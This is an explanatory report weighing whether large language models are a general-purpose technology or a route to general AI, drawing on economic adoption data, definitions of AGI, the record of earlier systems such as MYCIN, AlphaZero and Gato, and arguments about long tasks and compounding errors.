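# Are large language models a general-purpose technology or a route to general AI? The evidence on generality, long tasks and economic effects

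## The question and its terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict text. Most people first encountered the technology in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on such a model. LLM systems now write software, summarise contracts and help with research. Some forecasters see them as the first AI with broad competence and the ability to complete long tasks, and therefore as a route to general AI, meaning AI that matches capable people across nearly all cognitive work, including work nobody specifically trained it to do. Others see them as a general-purpose technology like electricity, with large effects that will take decades to arrive. The two descriptions are compatible, though people often argue as if they were not, and a good part of the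 dispute arises because both sides use their terms loosely.

### What an LLM-style system is

An LLM is first trained to predict text. Software cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A network called a transformer then mixes these lists, layer after layer, so that each token's numbers reflect the other tokens relevant to it. The output is a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, to lower the average of −log p(next token | tokens so far), which penalizes the network for giving the actual next token a low probability. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) distinguishes generative LLMs, which write text and are the subject of the dispute, from LLMs such as BERT, which turn text into numerical vectors for sorting and search.

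After this stage, a network continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, it may well produce another question, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and then on people's judgements about which of several answers is best.

That use of human judgements is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system produces attempts and training adjusts it towards the ones that scored well. Developers have since applied the method to verifiable tasks, which a program can score quickly, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. Many models trained this way write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer.

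The last layer is ordinary software. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a web search or a program that runs code. Agent software runs the model in a loop. It carries out each tool call, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the task is finished or the budget runs out. Memory files keep notes from earlier work. The resulting "agent" has no agreed definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that OpenAI stresses independent work on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses the model's control over its own process and its use of tools.

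An LLM-style system is the model together with all of this. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue for judging the whole system, since outsiders often cannot separate the parts and a score for the model alone is a poor guide to the product people use. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. The more the term covers, the easier it also is for "LLM-style systems are the general ones" to be true, and the less that result shows about text prediction itself.

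### General-purpose technology

*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth"?* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) gave the term "general-purpose technology" its standard meaning. Such a technology spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. *Generative AI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the electric dynamo, which kept spurring new inventions, with the lightbulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. Most technologies have all three traits to some extent, so the label is a matter of degree.

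AI is widely used, but most people still use it only lightly. Estimates of how many firms use it depend on which firms are surveyed. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), a longer article by the same economists, compares a US Census Bureau survey, in which roughly 17% of firms used AI in March 2026, with one by the consultancy McKinsey that put the share at 88% in November 2025. The Census sample represents American firms, few of which are large, while McKinsey's respondents come heavily from big corporations. Among workers, Gallup found that half had used AI on the job by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it daily. Most of these surveys count AI of every kind, so their figures are upper limits on LLM use.

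Improvement is easier to establish. Baily and colleagues require more output from the same inputs, a stricter test than rising scores, because a better model that costs proportionately more to train does not raise productivity. They find that the technology passes. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a comparable model about every eight months through 2024. A $349 graphics chip from 2007 performed 0.3 trillion operations a second and a $299 chip from 2024 performed 15.1 trillion, so a unit of computation became nearly sixty times cheaper.

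There is less evidence of further inventions than there appears to be. The list in the article by Baily and colleagues includes ChatGPT itself, the coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, and Google's document tool NotebookLM, all of which come from AI developers or large software companies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg meant invention in the *using* fields, such as a hospital or factory finding a new way to work. The article has some examples of this, such as agents that handle health-care paperwork, but its case studies also record disappointments. Research may be the most promising using field. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) cites a survey of more than 2,400 researchers in which 80% relied on general-purpose chatbots, though this does not show that they have invented anything with them yet.

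Most economists who have checked generative AI against the three marks of a general-purpose technology say it qualifies, though with varying degrees of caution. The OECD's *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* says that generative AI "appears to exhibit" all three. Baily and colleagues write of "suggestive evidence" in the longer article and of "clear signs" in the abstract of *Generative AI*, where they add that the gains will take a long time to come. LLMs easily meet the criterion of improvement and reasonably meet that of spread. They probably also lead to invention in the fields that use them, but it is still early.

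### General AI

General AI is another name for artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Mark Gubrud used that phrase in a 1997 article about military technology, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001. The term now has many definitions. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine of them and identifies two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

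The performance scale runs from "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better) through "Competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "Expert" (90th percentile) and "Exceptional" (99th) to "Superhuman". Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was rated superhuman but narrow. ChatGPT in September 2023 was rated general but only emerging, because it was competent at short essays and simple code but weaker at most other things. That rating is now out of date, but the grid still helps readers avoid the common mistakes of treating brilliance at one task as generality or the ability to attempt any task as competence.

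The standard for general AI depends on which people a system is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a system's English writing only with that of fluent, literate adults. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, tested on ten mental faculties such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system could beat the median of that sample at legal reasoning and still be worse than nearly every lawyer. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), cited in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), use a well-educated adult as the standard and a ten-part score.

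The definition also requires ability on new tasks, for a reason that goes back to the AI researcher François Chollet. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, he argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data even if the system has no general ability to reason. A system trained on each of a thousand jobs has one kind of breadth, but general AI is also supposed to handle jobs it wasn't trained on.

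Generality comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade it from 0 to 5. They give 1 to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, 2 to Waymo's self-driving car and 3 to the ChatGPT of 2022. A system graded 5 could perform every human cognitive task. The grade is an imprecise measure of how close a system is to general AI, because AI has a jagged profile, strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to general AI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

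### Two labels, four combinations

"General-purpose technology" describes an economic role that a technology acquires only through use, while "general AI" describes what a system can do. Morris and colleagues count a system as general once it has demonstrated the abilities, whether or not anyone deploys it. Broad ability isn't enough for the economic role because, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe, a technology also has to spread, improve and give rise to complementary inventions. Cognitive ability isn't required either, since electricity is a general-purpose technology and has none. A technology can therefore fit both labels, either one alone, or neither.

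| | Not general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a general-purpose technology** | AlphaGo | A general system that its developer never releases |
| **General-purpose technology** | Electricity, the internet | A general system at work throughout the economy |

The left-hand column is the only one with examples that everyone accepts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gave one side of the debate its name, would put today's LLM-style systems at the lower left. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig would already have put them in the right-hand column in 2023, because they argued that breadth was what mattered and that year's models had it. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth without reliable performance is not enough.

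The supposedly rival views may converge in the lower right. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan imagined chief executives handing most big decisions to AI. It asks how such a system could fall far short of general AI, and why anyone would call it normal. A commenter replied that many narrow systems might together do the same work, but also read Narayanan as expecting general AI eventually, later than most people do and only after long use in the real world. If that reading is right, the disagreement is about when and how the change arrives. The upper right deserves more attention than it gets, because a developer could build a general system and keep it for its own research, with no visible effect on productivity statistics.

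### Three meanings of "long-horizon"

The claim that LLM-style systems can complete long tasks is ambiguous because "long" can refer to the number of steps, the time a skilled person would need, or the time the machine spends running. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring a goal's complexity by the number of steps in the plan, with typical human effort as the baseline. This combines the two measures that matter most, steps and human time, though a task can be long by one measure and short by the other.

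A task with more steps can take less human working time. A computer game may last several thousand moves, yet a program may get through it in minutes. The rules never change, the score shows who is winning, and the developer can have the program play millions of practice games first. A new employee who has to find out why a supplier's invoices do not match the deliveries, and fix the problem, might need only a few hundred actions but a week of unfamiliar work. The instructions are incomplete, the relevant facts have to be gathered from colleagues and old emails, a wrong assumption on Monday spoils Thursday's work, and there is only one attempt. Measured by working time, the office job is the longer task, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reach a similar ordering with real systems. They rate AlphaGo's goal as less complex than Waymo's, although Go has more possible positions than the universe has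 atoms, because AlphaGo pursues one fixed aim while the car must balance several that change with the traffic.

In this report, a long-horizon task is one that takes a skilled person hours, days or longer and consists of many steps that depend on one another. How long a system runs is the weakest guide to whether a task qualifies. A thermostat runs for years, and an AI system might finish the invoice job in an hour or spend two days on it without making progress. Human working time can also mislead, because typing ten thousand addresses into a database takes weeks, but an error in one doesn't affect the next. The best-known measurements, by the research organisation METR, use human working time.

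### The two claims, and what each implies for 2030

The first claim is that only LLM-style systems are general. Other AI has beaten the best people at particular tasks, but on this view only LLM-style systems combine broad competence with the ability to finish long and unfamiliar work, so they are the route to general AI. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) supports the point about breadth, calling LLMs "the most significant expansion of generality in the history of digital tools", but that description does not imply that they will reach general AI.

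Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its economic and social effects will unfold over decades because applications and adoption move more slowly than invention. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean minor.

A forecaster who accepts the claim about generality would expect the descendants of today's LLMs, by 2030, to complete week-long and month-long projects with little checking in fields where nobody had specifically trained them. Other kinds of AI would still be unable to move from one field to another unless they were built around an LLM. Some people who accept the claim expect far more, and sooner. In the scenario AI 2027, as the magazine Prospect described it in *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), AI agents surpass people at virtually every task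 within two years. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that AI will be building its own better successors by 2028. But the claim sets no date, and someone could accept it and expect general AI in 2045.

A forecaster who takes the normal-technology view would expect AI to be used much more widely by 2030 and to have removed whole categories of routine tasks from many jobs. People would still direct and check the work, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing share of employees' work. Economic growth and unemployment would stay within the range seen in earlier technological booms.

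Much of what will happen by 2030, including higher test scores and more users, fits both forecasts, as would a stock-market bubble. Slow change in the labour market is evidence against the faster scenarios but not against every critic of the normal view. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, largely grants that work will still be recognisable in 2035 but maintains that AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier invention. Unsupervised success at long, unfamiliar work would better distinguish the two forecasts. Chollet, whom Thompson quoted in May 2026, said that AI could not yet do a single job from 2022 from end to end. Narayanan, by the forum commenter's account, has said that he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

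## What AI systems other than language models have been able to do

The claim that only LLM-style systems are general is also a claim about all other AI, which has a record of about fifty years. Programs without language models have prescribed antibiotics as well as specialists do, beaten world champions at chess and a team video game, and predicted the shapes of proteins. Many of their builders also aimed for generality, and some achieved a form of it.

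### Knowledge written in by hand

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised physicians on treating blood infections and meningitis. It was an expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. When the facts about a patient matched the pattern in a rule, the program carried out that rule's action. People wrote all the rules, and MYCIN did not learn from its cases.

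*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult meningitis cases. Eight outside specialists rated prescriptions from MYCIN and nine humans without knowing that one of the ten prescribers was a computer. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for five Stanford specialists and 30% for a medical student. No human prescriber scored higher than MYCIN, though ten cases is a small sample.

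This competence did not extend beyond what the rules covered. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reported that MYCIN returned "unrecognized response" when a user named a bacterium discovered after the program was completed. When told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would have killed the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died of fluid loss long before then. MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but not for illness or death.

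Engineers removed the medical rules from the expert system MYCIN to make EMYCIN, an empty framework for building new expert systems. They used it to build PUFF, which diagnosed lung conditions with 55 rules drawn from long work with one specialist. The framework could be reused for different subjects, but each program built on it could handle only the problems its rules covered.

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also relied on human knowledge but used far more computation. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them on more than 8,000 features. Its engineers had redesigned the scoring after it lost its first match to Kasparov in 1996. Both the search and the scoring were built for chess and would not have helped it play draughts.

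### Learning one family of tasks at a time

DeepMind's AlphaZero did without the human chess knowledge. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and had it play against itself. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, **p**, and a forecast of the result, v. A search then uses both to explore possible continuations and returns better move probabilities, **π**. When the game ends with result z (−1, 0 or +1), training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

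(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the game's result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the parameters small. The search chooses moves better than the network does alone, so training the network to imitate it gives the next search a better starting point. After four hours of training on about 5,000 specialised chips, AlphaZero was stronger than the champion chess program Stockfish. The fully trained version played Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28 games and drawing the rest.

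*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be both general and strong. That is true of the algorithm, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go.

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, did not need to be given the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) had it learn three functions. One turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, another predicts how a move will change that list and what reward will follow, and the third estimates the best moves and the eventual result. MuZero searches for moves inside this learned model instead of the real game. It matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a record average score across 57 Atari 2600 games. It still needed a score to learn from, and its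 designers did not attempt games with hidden information, such as poker.

Researchers had proposed the Atari games in 2013 as a test of general competence. Performance on each game is usually reported as (agent − random) / (human − random), so 100% means matching a human tester's score. A high average can hide complete failures. MuZero, for example, did no better than random play on Venture. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. The program learned 32 ways of playing, from heavy exploration to pure pursuit of points, and a rule for choosing among them in each game. The last game on which it passed the benchmark was Skiing, where the score comes only at the end and the program has to work out which early mistake slowed it down. Passing the benchmark on Skiing took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years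 of continuous play at the console's normal speed.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor to Agent57 that needed far less training. It scored about 862,000 on the game Asterix after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had scored 763,000 after 90 billion. But faster learning did not make a program trained on one game any better at another.

OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, is the best early example of an AI system making long sequences of decisions. A match involves about 20,000 steps, compared with about 80 moves in a typical chess game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it over ten months, after which it beat the world champions and won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Its developers helped it considerably by restricting play to 17 of the game's 117 characters and scripting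 some decisions, such as the order in which to buy items. They also rewarded it for intermediate events such as collecting resources, and found that this was important for successful training. When the game's publisher changed the rules, they had to adapt the network and train it further.

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts where the atoms in a protein lie, often about as accurately as an experiment would. It works from the protein's sequence of amino acids and related sequences from other organisms. DeepMind trained the 2020 version on roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had already determined. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts structures that include DNA, RNA and small molecules. Biologists use the predictions in many ways, but AlphaFold produces only structures and cannot design the next experiment.

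### One network for many tasks

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, tested whether a single network could do many of these things. Their network, Gato, used the same 1.2 billion parameters to play Atari, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It converted words, image patches, button presses and joint movements into tokens and learned to predict the text and action tokens, much as an LLM does.

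Gato learned 604 tasks, 596 of which involved controlling something, such as a game character or a robot arm. For most of these, Reed and colleagues trained it to imitate recordings of specialist programs that had already mastered the task. Gato reached at least half the specialist's score on more than 450 tasks. The researchers had hoped it could perform a new task after being shown a demonstration, but demonstrations were too long for its 1,024-token input, so they retrained it on examples of each new task.

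Gato's earlier training helped it learn some new tasks but not others. Its training data had shown the robot stacking only red blocks on blue ones. After training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded at the new task 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations. In a test on Atari boxing with a smaller version of Gato, the earlier training brought no benefit.

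DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned new tasks without retraining. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), the Adaptive Agents Team placed it in a simulated 3D world with hidden rules. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they came close together. Combining layouts, goals and rules gives more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The agent had several attempts at each task, and each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds. Its memory carried over between attempts, while its parameters stayed fixed. It tried combinations until it found one that worked, then did it faster.

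On 30 tasks that the team designed by hand and kept out of training, the agent improved about as quickly as human players. In one task that people could solve but the agent could not, the player had to use one object as a tool to move another, which rarely came up in the agent's training. Human players already knew about tools from everyday life, but the agent had no experience outside this world.

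### GPT-3 and tasks stated in words

By 2020, developers could adapt a language model to almost any text task, but they usually needed thousands of labelled examples and a further round of training for each. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could perform tasks without that further training. They gave it a written instruction, sometimes with one example and sometimes with as many as would fit in its input, typically 10 to 100. The model then continued the text without any change to its parameters.

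It answered 64.3% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with more. The last score matched the best specially trained systems working without reference material. It could also unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and use an invented word after seeing one definition. It did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and specially trained models still did better on many tests.

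These results were less impressive than beating a world champion, but they showed a different kind of breadth. AlphaZero and Agent57 used general training methods, but anyone who wanted a new skill had to build an environment, define a score and pay for another training run. GPT-3's users could describe a new task in ordinary language when they used the model, even if its developers had not anticipated that task.

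The Adaptive Agent later showed that a system other than a language model could also pick up a task without any change to its parameters. Language models, however, had learned from text, which contains traces of a vast range of tasks because people write about nearly everything they do. Text also supplies a language for requesting those tasks. The Adaptive Agent's training world of coloured shapes offered far less of both, even with 10⁴⁰ variations.

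Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned tasks afresh from the examples in its prompt or recognised tasks it had met in training. If it mostly recognised them, its breadth was still useful, but researchers could infer less from it about how such a model would handle new work. GPT-3 could attempt almost any written task, but only short ones, because the instruction, examples and answer together had to fit into 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. At that point OpenAI also had a system that could pursue a goal for 20,000 steps, but only in a single game.

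### The argument, premise by premise

The case for treating LLM-style systems as the only general ones can be set out as follows.

1. Earlier AI systems needed their own rules, rewards or training examples for each family of tasks.
2. None of them took up arbitrary new work on request.
3. LLM-style systems do take up such work.
4. LLM-style systems are therefore the only demonstrated route to generality.
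5. Forecasts of general AI should therefore follow the progress of LLM-style systems.

The historical premises hold up well if training examples count alongside rules and rewards. MuZero needed no rules and Gato needed no reward of its own, but people still had to supply a score or a set of recordings for each kind of task. The Adaptive Agent comes closest to being an exception because it took new goals on request, though these had to be written in an artificial notation and could only be about objects in its own world.

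The premise about LLM-style systems is too strong. It would be accurate to say that they do a very wide range of new work with uneven success. GPT-3 would attempt almost any written request but handled many of them badly, so it had breadth without the reliable performance that general AI requires. Developers now improve LLMs by reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, so some of the newer skill comes from a separate score for each family of tasks, as it did with Agent57. The contrast with earlier AI remains sharp only if skill gained this way carries over to work for which nobody built a score.

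With those corrections, a modest version of the first conclusion follows, which is that LLM-style systems are the only ones so far to have shown they can do a wide range of tasks on request. Calling them a "route" also implies that the same path continues all the way to general AI, which the record cannot establish.

### Harder cases and newer systems

OpenAI Five showed that an AI system can make long sequences of decisions without a language model. A Dota match lasts only about 45 minutes, though, so winning one takes many steps but too little human working time to count as a long-horizon task.

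AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, combine language models with automatic checking. AlphaProof (2024) trains a language model with AlphaZero's method. The model proposes steps of a mathematical proof in a formal language, software checks them, and training reinforces the steps that pass. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In AlphaEvolve (2025), language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method in use since 1969 requires.

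Both systems need the language model and the search to work, but the range of problems they can work on comes mostly from the language model. AlphaEvolve can move from matrix multiplication to scheduling work in a data centre because its models can write code for both. The search then finds better solutions to any problem for which somebody can supply an automatic test.

Some of the best recent systems have no language model at their core. Dreamer 4, which DeepMind researchers published in September 2025, learned a simulation of the game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised inside that simulation. It was the first program to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game itself. The task can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 succeeded in only a small fraction of attempts. It needed no live practice, which is an advance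 on OpenAI Five, but the result covers only one game.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (June 2025) is a more interesting possible exception. It learned from over a million hours of video to predict an abstract summary of what happens next instead of every pixel. After training on about 62 more hours of robot recordings, it could control robot arms in laboratories that weren't in its training data, with no reward for the task. A user gave it a picture of the desired result, and it planned movements to achieve it. This is new work on request in a sense, but the requests were for reaching, grasping and moving objects.

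The Tiny Recursive Model (October 2025) is a network with about 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its own answer. It solved about 45% of the test puzzles in the first version of ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that Chollet designed to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, and 8% in the harder second version. These scores were better than those of several LLMs many thousands of times its size, which is good evidence that solving abstract puzzles does not require a huge model trained on text. However, its developer trained it on ARC puzzles, including the worked examples that accompany the test puzzles, and it does nothing else, so its scores are no evidence that it can handle a broad range of tasks.

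The best-funded attempt at a different design may be AMI Labs, the Paris company that the AI researcher Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta. The company's *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) describes models that learn abstract representations of sensor data and ignore unpredictable details, the same general approach as V-JEPA 2. The results so far are narrow. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, researchers affiliated with AMI reported in October 2026 that a model with 109 million parameters had beaten the 72-billion-parameter LLM Qwen2.5, but on a custom measure of how well internal representations align. Another October result was a higher success rate for a robot arm on a laboratory's own test. FutureSearch gives AMI a 15% chance of showing a win over leading LLMs on a recognised or independently verified benchmark by the end of 2027. LeCun hopes for industrial use in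 2027.

### From the record to a forecast

The argument is weakest where it concludes that forecasts should follow LLMs because they are the only demonstrated route. One objection is that money and talent moved to LLMs, so other designs never had a fair trial. This is somewhat persuasive for the years since ChatGPT, but less so for the years before. OpenAI Five used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, where a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second. GPT-3 used about 3,640, less than five times as much. That gap does not look large enough to explain why OpenAI Five played a single game while GPT-3 attempted translation, arithmetic and trivia. DeepMind also later built Gato and the Adaptive Agent explicitly to be general.

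AI systems other than language models may now get a fairer test. IBM reports that AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion and that World Labs, AI researcher Fei-Fei Li's company, has raised another $1 billion. Both sums are much smaller than what the leading LLM developers spend, but they are enough for serious experiments. If these companies still have only narrow systems after several years, it will be harder to blame a lack of funding.

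Human brains are a better objection to the claim that language models are the only route to general AI. People acquire broad competence without first reading a large part of the internet, and they can learn to ski competently in a video game with far less than 41 years of practice. General intelligence by another route is therefore possible, and LeCun and the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton both argue for designs that learn more from experience. The brain's existence is a reason to keep some probability on a different kind of system, particularly in forecasts that run past 2030. But it doesn't show engineers how to build one or when one will arrive, and it is little evidence about what will be available in three years.

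In April 2019, just after OpenAI Five beat the world champions, a forecaster choosing the most impressive approach demonstrated so far would probably have picked reinforcement learning in games. GPT-3 appeared thirteen months later. The evidence for LLM-style systems is better now than the evidence for game-playing systems was then, because it shows breadth as well as strength. Still, such a large and recent surprise is a further reason not to assume that today's leading approach will be the last.

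The term "LLM-style" could be stretched to cover any system that turns out to be general. The definition already includes images, tools and reinforcement learning. If a future robot used LeCun's kind of model for all its planning and an LLM only to read instructions, enthusiasts could still call it LLM-style. One remedy is to agree in advance on a test of what the text-trained part contributes. Reed and colleagues ran a similar test on a smaller version of Gato. On two control tasks that involved no images, prior training on text and pictures alone either didn't help or did harm, so Gato's skill at control is poor evidence for the power of language. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, depends on its language models to write the programs. If the robot could take on unfamiliar jobs while its LLM only read the request, it should count as evidence against the claim that only LLM-style systems are general.

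## Arguments about whether language models can reach general AI

The record so far shows how broad LLM-style systems have become, but not whether further work on them will lead to general AI. Researchers therefore also argue from how the systems learn and act. Supporters argue that the training process favours learning more and more skills. Critics think this process leaves out something a general system needs, though they disagree about what that is. Several critics have made predictions, some of which have now been tested.

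### The case that they can

The argument that language models can reach general AI starts with text prediction. Many tokens are hard to predict without some skill, so a network that acquires the skill lowers its training penalty. Suppose a page reads "17 × 24 =" and continues with 408. A network that predicts only that a three-digit number follows might give 408 a probability of 1 in 900, for a penalty of −ln(1/900), or about 6.8. A network that can multiply might give it 95%, for a penalty of about 0.05. People also write proofs, court judgments and repair manuals, so training on varied text favours many skills at once.

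In a debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder, Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown compared text prediction with evolution, in which the simple rule of maximising offspring produced complex abilities. He noted that models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were absent from their training data, and that studies of their inner workings suggest pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. But training favours a skill only as far as it improves prediction, so a network may instead learn a shortcut that predicts the text nearly as well.

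Prediction alone teaches a model to write what people would probably write, including their mistakes. Reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable results then favours outputs that succeed. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by trial and error.

This kind of training needs some successes to reinforce, and the earlier training on text makes them more likely. If a problem takes 20 correct choices in a row, a program that gets each choice right one time in ten would solve it once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice it would never learn anything. A model that already gets each choice right nine times in ten would solve it about once in eight attempts.

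Tools and notes help models use these skills on longer tasks. A model can run its code to see whether it works, and it can save a decision in a memory file to use days later. The notes have to be right, but *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports that agents often fail to keep an accurate record of what the task requires, what they have finished and what they have found out. The paper's agent software therefore divides a long job into stages and has each change to the record checked independently.

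### Transfer and coverage

These steps explain why LLM-style systems keep improving. That improvement could become general in two ways. One is transfer, where training on some tasks improves performance on tasks the model was never trained on. A model that learned to find faults in code might become better at finding faults in a contract. The other is coverage, where developers train the model on nearly every task that people want done. To cover contract review, they would pay lawyers to work through thousands of contracts and train the model on the results.

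In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) makes the case for covering tasks through training data, arguing that developers can automate a task by paying enough people to let themselves be recorded doing it and adding the recordings to the next training run. This is a good answer to the claim that AI could never do a particular office job. It works less well for jobs that keep changing or whose important decisions do not appear on a screen.

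Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab, think coverage is a hopeless route to general intelligence. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), a podcast from the venture-capital firm Sequoia, they defend what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, not least because it contains other agents, so there will always be more to learn. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Nobody can record an expert doing this, and people would have to solve the problem themselves before they could produce useful artificial training data.

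Somebody already knows how to do most paid work, unlike the work in the drone example. Covering those tasks in training could therefore transform the economy even if the systems still failed the definition of general AI, which includes work that nobody specifically trained them for. In practice the two routes also mix, because developers have far fewer tasks to cover if skill transfers to neighbouring ones.

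The evidence for transfer to new tasks is mixed. Gato's earlier training helped it stack new blocks but did not help it play the video game Boxing. Success on new Olympiad problems is better evidence, but these problems resemble the training problems and have answers that a program can check. Transfer from verifiable tasks to work that no program can score, such as judging whether a business plan is sound, is more important. As of late 2026, the evidence for this kind of transfer is mostly indirect, which is probably the largest gap in the case that LLMs can reach general AI.

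Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding systems for measured consequences instead of an expert's opinion. A language tutor's reward could be its student's exam results, and a health assistant's could combine heart rate, sleep and activity. They argue that experts' ratings limit performance, because a system cannot discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. But an exam result may take months and depends on much besides the tutor, whereas a code test takes seconds and a developer can run it millions of times.

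### Do errors compound?

LeCun's best-known objection is that LLMs' errors compound as they produce text one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. If every token has some chance of being wrong, and no mistake can be undone, the chance that an answer is correct falls exponentially with its length. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) traces the most-cited version of this argument to a paper LeCun wrote in 2022. He was still making the argument in September 2025, when he told a New York University seminar that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

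The same algebra applies to the steps of a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Its chance of success falls to one half at

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If steps succeed independently and any failure ruins the task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. For an office job of 300 actions, raising the per-step rate from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of success from 5% to 74%. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step, which would hardly show on a short test, therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

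The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Recovery matters even more. If an agent errs on 1% of its steps but catches and repairs 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting harm, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693.

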